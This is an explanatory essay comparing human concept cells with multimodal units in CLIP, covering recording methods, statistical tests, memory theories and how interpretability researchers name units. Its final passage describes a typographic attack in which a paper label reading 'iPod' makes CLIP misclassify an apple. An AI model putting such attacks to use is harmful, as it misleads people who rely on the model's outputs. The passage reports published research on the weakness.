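# Artificial and biological neurons: how far the comparison holds in AI interpretability

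## The two kinds of neuron and the question between them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal workings. Such a network consists of many small computing elements called neurons, after the cells of the brain. Since 2021, the standard example used to compare the two kinds of neuron has been a cell in the human hippocampus that responds to one film star and an element of an OpenAI model that responds to one superhero. The value of this example depends on what the two have in common beyond being called neurons and responding to pictures of a particular person or character.

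Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described the cell in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). It was in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, and it responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. It did not respond to other drawings or to pictures of someone else as Catwoman. Because a photograph and a row of letters share hardly any shapes, the team argued that no simple visual feature could explain the response and that it was compatible with an abstract representation of the person's identity. Researchers later called cells of this sort concept cells.

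The artificial element in this comparison belongs to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that it gives a high output for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". Because the word is "spider" and the element also responds to actual spiders, the match with the Halle Berry cell is looser than it first appears. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, nevertheless described "a remarkable resemblance". The paper's list of contributions credits different people with finding the Spider-Man element and with drawing the connection to the brain, which became the framing of the whole article. The parallel has since been used in teaching. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* presents the 2005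 cells as the inspiration for the 2021 paper and the CLIP elements as "the equivalent phenomenon".

### A unit and a cell

From here on, "unit" means an artificial neuron and "cell" a biological one. (Neurophysiologists also say "unit" for a cell that an electrode picks up, as Quian Quiroga's team does, which can confuse anyone who reads the two literatures together.)

A unit is a short calculation:

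output = f(w·x + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the products. The function f then turns the total into the output. A common choice for f is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into 0.

Suppose a unit has three inputs, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −1.5. If the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. Adding the bias gives 1.5, which is positive, so the output is 1.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 4, the weighted sum falls to 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, the bias takes it to −1.5, and the rectifier makes the output 0. Because its weight is negative, increasing the second input lowers the weighted sum. The bias works as a threshold, since the weighted sum has to exceed 1.5 before the output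 rises above zero.

Most units in a network take as inputs the outputs of units in earlier layers. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases so that the network as a whole does its task better. The Spider-Man unit responds to Spider-Man because of the weights that training left in it and in all the layers before it, though nothing in its formula refers to him. The part of CLIP that contains this unit is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a "neuron" there is one formula with a separate output for each position.

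A neuron receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses, many of which sit on its dendrites, thin branches extending from the cell body. At a typical synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical that raises the receiving cell's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition). These changes combine, and when the voltage near the cell body crosses a threshold, the cell sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, along a fibre called the axon to synapses on other cells. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so researchers often summarize a cell's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per unit of time. For example, six spikes in 300 milliseconds is a rate of 20 per second.

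An artificial neuron's inputs correspond to the activity of sending cells, its weights to the strengths of synapses, its bias to the firing threshold, and its output to the firing rate. The rectifier also has a biological parallel, since it never gives a negative output and a cell cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. But the comparison ignores the timing of spikes. Six spikes in a tight burst give the same rate as six spaced evenly over the same period. It also wrongly treats dendrites as simple wires.

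### How the word came to be shared

The unit began as a model of the cell. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the fact that spikes are all-or-none: a cell either fires or does not. Its firing at a given moment can therefore stand for a statement that is either true or false, and a net of cells can carry out logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". To make the mathematics work, they assumed that a fixed number of active synapses fires a cell whatever its history, that the only delay that matters occurs at synapses, that a single active inhibitory synapse stops a cell from firing, and that the net never changes.

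McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a logician, knew that real cells violate these assumptions. Learning, for example, alters the net. They argued that any net that changes can be replaced by a fictitious net of unchanging neurons that gives the same results, but warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." They also proved that a net under one rule of inhibition always has a counterpart under another that gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. Their paper, from which the artificial neuron descends, thus showed that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which is a reason for caution about inferring mechanism from behaviour.

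They also argued that, for almost any pattern of firing in a net, one can construct a single neuron that fires if and only if that pattern has occurred. For example, a very brief touch of something cold on the skin produces a feeling of heat, and they designed a net for this with one neuron "whose activity implies" the sensation of heat and another for cold. Designing such a net on paper is not evidence that the brain uses it.

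Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, moved the idea towards engineering. He described the perceptron as "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine", and used "association cells" and "A-units" interchangeably for its middle elements. An A-unit adds up its excitatory and inhibitory inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. This is the formula above with the bias set to minus the threshold and an on-or-off step in place of the rectifier. He also mentioned, but did not pursue, a version closer to today's units, in which the unit fires at a frequency that depends on its total input. Unlike the nets of 1943, the 1958 perceptron learned, but it adjusted one value for each sending unit, whereas a modern network has a separate weight for every connection.

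Rosenblatt criticized the earlier logical models, partly because they required unrealistically specific stimuli to make a cell fire. He hoped his own theory would serve as "a bridge between biophysics and psychology", as he put it in the abstract, and he also wanted to avoid getting entangled in the details of particular organisms. Engineers continued to leave out those details but mostly dropped the aim of connecting biophysics and psychology. They kept the name "neuron" for the formula even after it was no longer a theory of the brain.

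In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perceptual psychology. He held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of the very many cells at the upper levels of the sensory system. In his view, each of these cells stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word names, and a high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is present. If this is right, we can learn part of what a person perceives by finding out what one cell responds to. Much of the appeal of studying an artificial network one unit at a time rests on a similar hope, though people usually don't argue for it as Barlow did.

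### Words for what a neuron responds to

The fewer things a cell or unit responds to, the more selective it is. It is invariant if it responds in the same way to one thing across changes in how that thing appears. Quian Quiroga's team deliberately defined invariance loosely, as activation "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" by different pictures of one individual, landmark or object. Selectivity and invariance are independent. A cell that fires for one publicity photograph of Halle Berry but no other picture of her is very selective and not at all invariant. A unit that responds to any human face, large or small, in profile or from the front, is invariant but not very selective. The 2005 cell attracted attention because it was both highly selective and highly invariant.

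Whether a neuron is selective is a separate question from how the whole system stores what it knows. In a localist representation, each unit stands for one thing, so ten units can stand for ten people. In a distributed representation, a person corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many people. Ten units that are each either on or off can form 1,024 patterns. If every pattern stood for a different person, each unit would be on for 512 people, and asking what one unit "means" would have no useful answer. Most proposals fall between these extremes. Quian Quiroga's team called the code they had found sparse, meaning that a small number of cells responds to any one thing, but a cell may respond to more than one.

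The grandmother cell is the extreme form of the localist idea, a hypothetical cell that stands for one familiar thing and nothing else. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a joke. In a lecture at MIT in 1969, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional Russian surgeon who removes every brain cell that encodes a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. Around the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units" for complex stimuli. Lettvin's term never had a settled meaning. Some writers took it to mean a cell for one's own grandmother, others a cell for grandmothers in general, and it was unclear whether her voice or the smell of her house should also excite the cell. Barwich cites Barlow's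 1972 paper once for dismissing the idea and once as the work of its champions. Both readings have some basis, since Barlow thought that a few cells, but more than one, represented each percept.

Barwich, following the psychologist Max Coltheart, points out that evidence against grandmother cells is not necessarily evidence against localist coding. In some localist models of reading, the unit for the word "dog" becomes partly active when the input is "log". Because the unit responds to more than one word, it fails the strict test for a grandmother cell, but it still represents only "dog". Knowing what excites a neuron is therefore not enough to determine what it represents.

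### Three claims of resemblance

The statement that artificial neurons resemble biological ones combines three claims: that they respond to similar things, that they detect those things by similar means, and that their responses have similar effects. The first can be true even if the other two are false. A smoke alarm and a nose both respond to smoke, but they detect it differently, and the alarm rings while a person who smells smoke may remember leaving the oven on.

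The response claim is that units and cells respond to similar things. It is the most modest of the three claims and the easiest to test, because an experimenter can show the same pictures to a person and a network and compare the results. The Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man unit support it, but how strongly depends on how they would respond to untested pictures. Quian Quiroga's team acknowledged that a short session with a patient covers only a tiny portion of the possible stimuli. Further recordings, statistical tests of selectivity and direct comparisons bear mainly on this claim.

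A stronger claim, the computation claim, is that units and cells produce their responses in a similar way. OpenAI moved towards it when it wrote that the CLIP units gave a clue to what may be "a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction. Similar responses are weak evidence for a common mechanism. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want interpretability researchers to borrow methods from neuroscience, illustrate why with a cash register. It can be described at three levels, which they take from the vision scientist David Marr: what it computes (addition), the procedure it follows (for instance, adding the digits from the right and carrying) and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two registers that always give the same total may differ in procedure and in parts. Supporting the computation claim therefore requires examining what dendrites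 and synapses do, and whether the single unit is a natural part of a network at all.

The role claim is that a unit plays a part in its network like the part a concept cell plays in a mind. Quian Quiroga's team suggested that concept cells in the hippocampus help turn what a person sees into long-term memories, and noted that patients who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images normally. So the cells are probably not what lets a person see that a face is Halle Berry's. The Spider-Man unit, by contrast, is in a network that only matches pictures with captions and keeps no record of the pictures it has processed.

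A shortened quotation shows how easily this difference is overlooked. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* quotes Quian Quiroga on the passage from visual shapes to "conceptual information". His words to *New Scientist* were "conceptual memory-related information", and a note in the article explains that Goh's team left out the part about memory as less relevant. The omission is harmless for the response claim, but it removes the main point of comparison for the role claim, and no collection of pictures can restore it. Much better evidence for the role claim comes from experiments that silence or stimulate a cell or a unit and then record what the person or the network can no longer do, which is the kind of experiment the surgeon in Lettvin's joke had in mind.

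## Recordings from single cells in the human medial temporal lobe

Recording from a single cell in a living person requires a wire in the brain, so researchers depend on patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. Most of them have epilepsy. Drugs fail to control the seizures in about a quarter of people with the disease, and surgeons may then consider removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings do not show where that is, the surgeons implant thin probes called depth electrodes in the likely places and wait for seizures, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Meanwhile, the patient can look at pictures, follow instructions and describe what they see. Many of the recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, the amygdala and neighbouring cortex, because some forms of epilepsy involve this region.

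### How the recordings are made

An ordinary depth electrode measures the combined activity of many cells. To record single cells, researchers thread a bundle of microwires, each 40 micrometres wide, through a hollow depth electrode until they stick out 3 to 5 millimetres past its tip. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe a bundle of eight recording wires and one reference wire. Each recording wire picks up spikes from nearby cells, on top of background noise from cells further away.

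Researchers next work out which spikes came from which cell, a step called spike sorting. Software filters the recording to keep only its fast changes, marks each point where the voltage crosses a threshold, and groups the marked spikes by shape, because spikes from one cell tend to look alike on a given wire. Researchers count a group as a single cell if, among other things, its spikes almost never come within 3 milliseconds of each other, since a cell needs a moment to recover after firing. A group that fails these checks is probably a mixture of several cells, and researchers count it separately.

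Spike sorting can reveal a cell that would otherwise be missed. In one 16-minute recording by Rey's team, a single wire in a patient's hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes. One cell, which produced 4% of them, fired strongly for a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, which produced 1%, fired for the Taj Mahal, but its response did not show up in the unsorted recording. Nearby cells in this region typically respond to unrelated things, as these two did.

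The other difficulty is finding a picture that makes a given cell fire. In a screening session of about half an hour, the patient sees around 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order. To keep their attention on the screen, patients press a key to show whether the picture contained a person. The researchers then work out which pictures evoked a response and hold a second session, where they can show new variants of those pictures. This session usually takes place within a few hours, because the wires can shift and lose the cell.

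### Pictures, written names and voices

Quian Quiroga and colleagues followed this procedure in 2005 with eight patients over 21 sessions. They recorded 993 signals, of which 343 came from single cells and 650 were mixtures. For each signal, they took the median number of spikes over a picture's six showings, counting from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A signal counted as responsive if this median was at least two for some picture and exceeded the average count before pictures appeared by five standard deviations (a measure of how much the count normally varies). Of the 993 signals, 132 met this strict criterion, and they responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures.

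The team then tested whether a responsive signal was invariant. One example is the cell that made the study famous, which fired for the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patient saw 87 pictures, seven of them of Aniston alone. The researchers set a threshold at a high number of spikes and lowered it step by step. At each step they calculated the share of the seven Aniston pictures that reached the threshold (the hit rate) and the share of the other 80 that did (the false-positive rate). Plotting one rate against the other gives an ROC curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen Aniston picture evoked more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counted as half. If a cell's firing is unrelated to who is in the picture, the area is about 0.5. For this cell it was 1.00, because every Aniston picture evoked more spikes than every other picture.

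To see how easily a high area could arise by chance, the researchers computed the area for 99 random sets of seven pictures. A signal passed if its real area was larger than all 99. About one signal in a hundred would pass by chance, but 51 of the 132 passed, 30 of them single cells.

The test is less strict than the fame of the Aniston cell suggests. The lowest area under the ROC curve among the 51 signals that passed was 0.76, which means that a picture of something else evoked the stronger response in roughly a quarter of comparisons. Eight of the 51 responded to two people or things, although six of those eight were mixtures and may have contained two cells that each responded to one. Only eight of the 132 responsive signals, less than 1% of all signals recorded, responded to both a person or thing and its written name but not to other names. The Halle Berry cell, which researchers usually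 compare with artificial units, is one of these eight.

One mixed signal responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House and of the Baha'i Temple in India. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House, so the team treated them as one landmark. The signal may have followed the patient's belief, but the buildings also look rather alike, so their shape could explain the response to both. Shape is harder to use as an explanation for the signal's response to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower".

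In 2009 Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues extended the test to names spoken in a computer-generated voice, in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. Spoken names, unlike pictures and written names, have no visual features. One hippocampal cell fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, for her written name and for her spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A cell in the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus and supplies much of its input, fired for Saddam Hussein in all three forms and for nothing else in the session. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells, cites both cases. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that fired for a picture of a banana, the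 smell of banana and the written word.

The response to names depends on where a cell lies. In 2005 the parahippocampal cortex, beside the hippocampus, had the highest share of responsive signals that passed the picture test, 11 out of 20, compared with 27 out of 60 in the hippocampus. But its cells do much worse when the written name has to work as well. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found that 31 of 98 selective cells in the hippocampus and 40 of 93 in the amygdala also responded to the name, but only 15 of 123 in the parahippocampal cortex. (Their counts, like those of most later studies, include mixtures.)

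### What a short session can miss

All of these patients had epilepsy that drugs could not control. Usually only a few of the sites where surgeons place electrodes turn out to help start seizures, but years of seizures and medication may have affected the other sites too. The surgeons also decide where the wires go, and scans are too coarse to show which part of the hippocampus a wire has reached.

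The medial temporal lobe has about a billion cells, so the 993 recorded signals represent roughly one cell in a million. Each patient saw about 100 pictures. A cell that responds only to a café in the patient's home town will look unresponsive unless the pictures include that café. A session is therefore more likely to find cells that respond to many things, and it will miss most of the other things those cells respond to. Both problems make it harder to estimate how many people or objects one cell responds to, and therefore to tell whether any of the cells is a grandmother cell.

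The pictures are also not a fair sample of what a person knows. Rey's team reports that pictures of relatives, the patients themselves and the researchers who visit them are the most likely to evoke a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers. Current events may matter too. Four weeks before the wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton, one patient had a cell that fired for each of them and for the two together, though the patient later said they were not particularly fond of royal family matters. Researchers choose familiar pictures because these are more likely to evoke responses, so the share of responsive cells in a study depends partly on how well the researchers know the patient.

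### Why researchers call them concept cells

The name "concept cell" is based on the cells' invariance and on evidence about when they fire and what changes their firing. Invariance alone would justify only a more cautious name, such as "identity cell".

In monkeys, cells in the last purely visual area respond about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. Concept cells take about 300 milliseconds on average, although that visual area connects directly to theirs. Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time to turn what the person sees into a single concept for use in memory. The delay makes it unlikely that concept cells take part in the first rapid analysis of a picture, but it does not show what the brain does during that time.

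These cells' firing also follows recognition. When researchers showed pictures so briefly that patients sometimes recognized them and sometimes did not, the cells fired only when the patient recognized the picture, even though the picture and its duration were the same. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes a similar experiment with blends of two faces. A cell that fired for Whoopi Goldberg and not for Bob Marley responded strongly to a blend when the patient took it for Goldberg, but not when they took it for Marley. The paper also cites work in which cells responded to pictures that patients did not consciously see, so the link with awareness is probably a matter of degree.

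Concept cells can fire when the patient sees no picture. Patients watched short video clips and later described them from memory, and cells that had fired during a clip fired again when the patients recalled that clip. Niediek and colleagues found the same when patients recalled a story about people and things for which the team had found cells. Cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the picture they responded to came up than when the patient was recalling other items, but cells in the parahippocampal cortex did not. The CLIP unit that responds to Spider-Man cannot do this, because it produces an output only when the network receives an image.

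A cell can also begin to respond to something new within a session. Ison and colleagues found a cell that fired for one thing but not another, say Jennifer Aniston but not the Eiffel Tower. They then showed the patient an edited picture of Aniston at the Eiffel Tower. After several viewings, the cell also fired for the tower by itself. The simplest explanation is that the tower now reminded the patient of Aniston, and the cell still responded only to the thought of her. If so, the cell should respond later to the tower than to her picture, because the patient has to see the tower before thinking of Aniston. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, report that in about half of the cases the timing of the two responses did not differ significantly. They conclude that in those cases the cell itself had changed. Reminding remains a good explanation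 for the other half.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded from 2,512 cells in 12 patients. For each patient, they chose four pictures that were likely to make cells fire. On each trial, the patient read a question such as "Bigger?", saw two of the pictures one after the other, and said which picture answered it. The team found 128 cells that responded to exactly one of the four pictures. They counted 61 of these as concept cells because they also responded more strongly to questions that named the thing in that picture.

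One of them fired for a picture of a tie. When the tie came first and a strawberry second, the cell also fired during the strawberry, but about 400 milliseconds later than it would have for a tie. Thirty-three of the 61 cells showed this kind of late response. It disappeared when the patient only had to count red crosses between the pictures, or had to compare each picture with some third thing named in the question. The cells also showed no reliable late response when the question was which picture was brighter, which a patient can answer without thinking about what the pictures show. The tie cell's response to the strawberry therefore depended on whether the patient needed to think about the tie. The experiment does not show that the cells do the comparing, since they may simply fire whenever the patient has in mind the picture they respond to. Unlike Ison's composite pictures, the task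 did not seem to change the cells' responses permanently.

### Cells that fire for related people

Some concept cells respond to more than one person, often people with a clear connection. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T, for his written name, and for the actor Dolph Lundgren. Both men played opponents of Rocky Balboa in the *Rocky* films, but the cell did not fire for Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as a sign that the cell reflects an association from the patient's own experience, because a cell that represented the category "characters in *Rocky*" should have fired for Stallone too.

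One cell fired for Jennifer Aniston and for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but for no one else in the cast. Kubska and Kamiński suggested that it probably responded to the concept of the series, but its lack of response to the other cast members counts against this. Personal association has also been proposed, though that explanation is flexible enough to cover almost any pair of celebrities. Patients' own reports are better evidence for association. Bausch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which cells often responded to several pictures when the patient reported a stronger connection between those pictures than between others. Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, also identified cells that responded to several things, most of them associated. Other researchers argue that some of these cells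 respond to faces that look alike.

### Reactivation during sleep

If concept cells help store memories, they might be active again during sleep, when the brain is thought to strengthen new memories. In rats and mice, each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular spot, and during later rest and sleep the cells fire again in the order the animal visited those spots. Niediek and colleagues looked for something similar in 17 patients over 40 nights. They recorded 1,415 cells, 86 of which responded to one picture and its written name. Each evening the patient learned an illustrated story linking the pictures for which the team had found responsive cells, and retold it until they had recalled it correctly six times.

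The team measured whether two cells were active together by counting each cell's spikes in quarter-second slices of the recording and correlating the counts. During slow-wave sleep, the deep stage that researchers link to this kind of memory, pairs of concept cells in the hippocampus had an average correlation of 0.039, compared with 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive cells with similar firing rates. The gap was much wider during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus, at 0.182 compared with 0.040. The concept-cell averages come from only 13 or 14 pairs.

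It is harder to show that the story caused the cells to fire together. Every story used all the pictures that had worked that morning, so the team had no concept cells for things outside the story to use as a comparison. Instead they looked at a larger group of cells that responded to one picture but not necessarily to its name, and tested whether pairs of cells that fired together during recall also did so at other times. The correlation was statistically significant for slow-wave sleep (0.202). It was slightly higher for the period before the patient had seen the story (0.220), but not significant, because the team had only about half as many pairs for that period. The result is therefore consistent with the cells already tending to fire together before the patient learned the story.

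The order of firing did not match the story. In the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep, 11 of the 28 pairs with a clear firing order fired in the order of the story, no more than chance would give. Niediek's team thinks the result differs from that in rodents because a rat's place cells have a preferred firing order but no fixed content before learning, so a new route can take over that order. A concept cell already responds to a particular person or thing, so the team argues that the order in which a story mentions people has to be stored in some other way.

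### Pointers for memories of events

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory of events in one's own life, such as a lesson in which a teacher pointed to Paris on a map, from semantic memory of general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that the hippocampus and the cortex differ mainly in the kind of association they store. In their account, knowledge in the cortex is ordered, so that an apple is a fruit and fruit is food, while the hippocampus stores links formed by experience between things that need not belong together, such as a friend and the café where you met.

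On this account, concept cells are pointers, which hold little information themselves but lead to where it is stored. The cells for one person form an assembly. A photograph of the person, their voice or their name activates some of its cells, which then activate the rest. The assembly then activates the parts of the cortex that store what the person looks and sounds like. Two assemblies can share cells, and that overlap records an association between the two things they represent. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues similarly argue that cells in this region mostly lack sensory detail, and that a full memory needs both them and the cortex. When Rey and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to decode the cells' firing, they noted that it revealed which person a patient was looking at but generally not which picture.

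Studies of people with brain damage support this kind of division. After surgeons removed H.M.'s medial temporal lobe on both sides to treat his epilepsy, he could no longer form new memories. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not recall where it was or who came. Yet he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. People with semantic dementia, which mainly damages the front of the temporal lobe, show roughly the opposite pattern. They lose their knowledge of concepts but keep much of their memory for events.

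Recordings from the cortex provide less evidence. Cells in the parahippocampal cortex respond to many different places, and cells in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, respond to many different faces, so both take part in broader codes than hippocampal cells do. But very few researchers have recorded single cells in the front of the temporal lobe, where the account places the centre of general knowledge. Even in the hippocampus, a cell's responses may not show which kind of memory they belong to. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that fired for pictures of an airplane and for Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*, and they say it might reflect either a memory of watching the film or simply knowing that he was in it.

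Researchers who agree on the pointer idea still disagree about how long the brain needs the pointers. Niediek and colleagues suggest that reactivation strengthens links within the cortex until a memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. Arruda and Quian Quiroga favour theories in which detailed memories of events always depend on it, partly because concept cells still fire for people the patient has known about for years. That observation shows that the cells are active when someone recognizes a familiar person, but not that the memory would fail without them.

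### Whether context changes the firing

If the same assembly represents Jennifer Aniston in every memory that involves her, the hippocampus needs some other way to keep those memories distinct. Many researchers believe it uses separate sets of cells for similar events, a principle known as pattern separation. On that view, some cells should be conjunctive, firing for a person in one event but not in another.

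Researchers have reported conjunctive cells in people. They asked patients to imagine a series of unique episodes and later recall them, and found cells that were active both times for the same episode. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the comparison rested on a single trial of imagining and one of recall. They add that a patient may just have thought of the same person both times, which would activate an ordinary concept cell each time. A fair test needs at least two memories involving the same person. According to their review, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, with more trials, and found no evidence of conjunctive cells. Quian Quiroga co-authored both the study and the review, and the study's small sample of cells could have missed a rare type.

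Niediek's team in Bonn, which works independently of Quian Quiroga's, also found stable responses. Many of their concept cells responded to the same thing for at least 24 hours and across several tasks. Another Bonn study, by Bausch and colleagues, shows that the task still affects how much a cell fires. Responses were shorter and weaker when patients were counting crosses, and stronger when the relevant picture came second in a comparison. These results are compatible if context changes the strength and timing of a response but not the concept that evokes it.

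In the 2005 recordings, however, the Aniston cell fired for all seven pictures of her alone but not for pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. Perhaps the patient attended to Pitt, or perhaps the cell's response to Aniston depended on who else was in the picture. The recording does not show which explanation is right, because the patient's only task was to report whether there was a face.

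## Multimodal units in CLIP and how units get their names

Recording time with patients is limited, but researchers can run millions of images through CLIP, record every unit's output, and repeat this whenever they think of a new test. Researchers therefore have far more evidence about what a CLIP unit responds to than about any concept cell. But a unit has only a number after training. The Spider-Man unit is number 244 in its layer, and people chose its name by looking at some of the images that give it a high output. They might have chosen another name if they had looked at other images.

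### How CLIP learned from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 images with their texts and adjusts the weights so that each image's list becomes more similar to the list for its own text and less similar to the lists for the other 32,767. Nobody labels what the images contain. Anything in an image that helps match it to its text is useful, such as a face, a costume or a printed word.

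OpenAI collected CLIP's training images by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, including the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and kept up to 20,000 images for each. Famous people and characters are therefore probably as prominent in CLIP's training data as in the picture sets that researchers show to patients.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

Goh's team studied only the image network, so any word a unit responds to is part of a picture. They concentrated on the roughly 2,560 units in the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized version of CLIP. As *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes, they started by running a large collection of images through the network and looking at the ones that gave each unit its highest output. Goh and his colleague Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man unit this way.

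They also synthesized images. A program starts with an image, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's output, changes the pixels to raise that output, and repeats this many times. The result shows what excites the unit without depending on which photographs the researchers have. But if a unit responds to several things, the resulting image tends to mix them all together or show only one. The team therefore added a term that steers the image towards a theme such as faces, logos or text, and made a separate image for each theme. Finally, they rendered English words as images and recorded which words gave each unit its highest output.

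With these tools, the team inspected 50 units sampled from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic, meaning that each unit responded to several unrelated things that made sense individually. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. With only 50 units, the true interpretable share could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The figure also depends on what the team counted as a theme, and people find themes easily.

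### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and *Friends*

The Spider-Man unit responds to the costume, the word "spider", Spider-Man's civilian identity Peter Parker, and heroes and villains from half a century of *Spider-Man* comics and films. For contrast, Goh's team showed a unit from Inception v1, an older network trained to sort photographs into categories, that responds to photographs of human faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The team found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but found one for *Friends* that responds to her.

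The team tested the Donald Trump unit most thoroughly. To see how it behaves across its whole range of responses, not only the strongest, they divided that range into equal steps and looked for a fixed number of images at each step. They then sorted the roughly 650 images into categories by hand, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Over 90% of the images that evoked a response more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

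A very strong response is therefore a reliable sign of Trump, but the test does not measure how many pictures of Trump evoke one. Weak responses are vastly more common than strong ones, so pictures of Trump that evoke only a weak response would be hard to pick out from the many unrelated images that do the same. The team acknowledges this limit and ran a second test that avoids it. They searched the web for photographs of Trump and ten other public figures giving speeches, and compared the unit's typical response to each person. The unit responded most strongly to Trump, by a wide margin, followed by people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The team compares a person unit to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

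The unit's most negative values came from images of rappers, video games, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Because only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, the team collected 20 more without first checking the unit's response, and these also gave clearly negative values. But these values are weighted sums taken before the rectifier, which sets negative sums to zero, so later layers receive the same output from this unit for a rainbow flag as for any other image with a negative sum.

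Another of the team's examples shows that a unit's strongest responses can be misleading. The unit they call the East Africa unit responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium responses, which are much more common, mostly follow the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the top images would conclude that the unit detects references to a region, and would miss most of what it does. The region in the name is also doubtful, since the country name that activates the unit most strongly is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

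### People and places without a unit

Most of the people CLIP recognizes have no unit of their own. The network represents them with combinations of units, often units for related things. For example, the Trump unit helps represent Pence. Which people get a unit varies between versions of CLIP, and Trump is the only person Goh's team found a unit for in every version. They think whether a person gets a unit depends on how often that person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them, and suggest that Hillary Clinton would probably have had one if OpenAI had collected the data in 2016 rather than 2019.

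The team also found examples of how units combine. The units that contributed most to the word "bored" were ones they had named "relaxed" and "grumpy". They built a simple classifier for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, using only about three units per category. Its five best guesses included the right category 56.4% of the time, which was poor by 2021 standards but far better than chance.

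OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. But the researchers found neither a San Francisco unit nor a clean combination of units for things like "California" and "city". They believe the information is somewhere in the network's activity, perhaps as a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of many units.

This failure is more informative than a similar one in a patient would be, because the researchers can examine all of the layer's few thousand units, whereas a recording reaches only a tiny share of a patient's cells. The team picked the Spider-Man unit from thousands as a striking example, and CLIP can recognize a person or place without any such unit.

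### The apple and the iPod

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that it used text to classify images, he proposed trying to fool it with writing, which the team called a typographic attack. They taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one.

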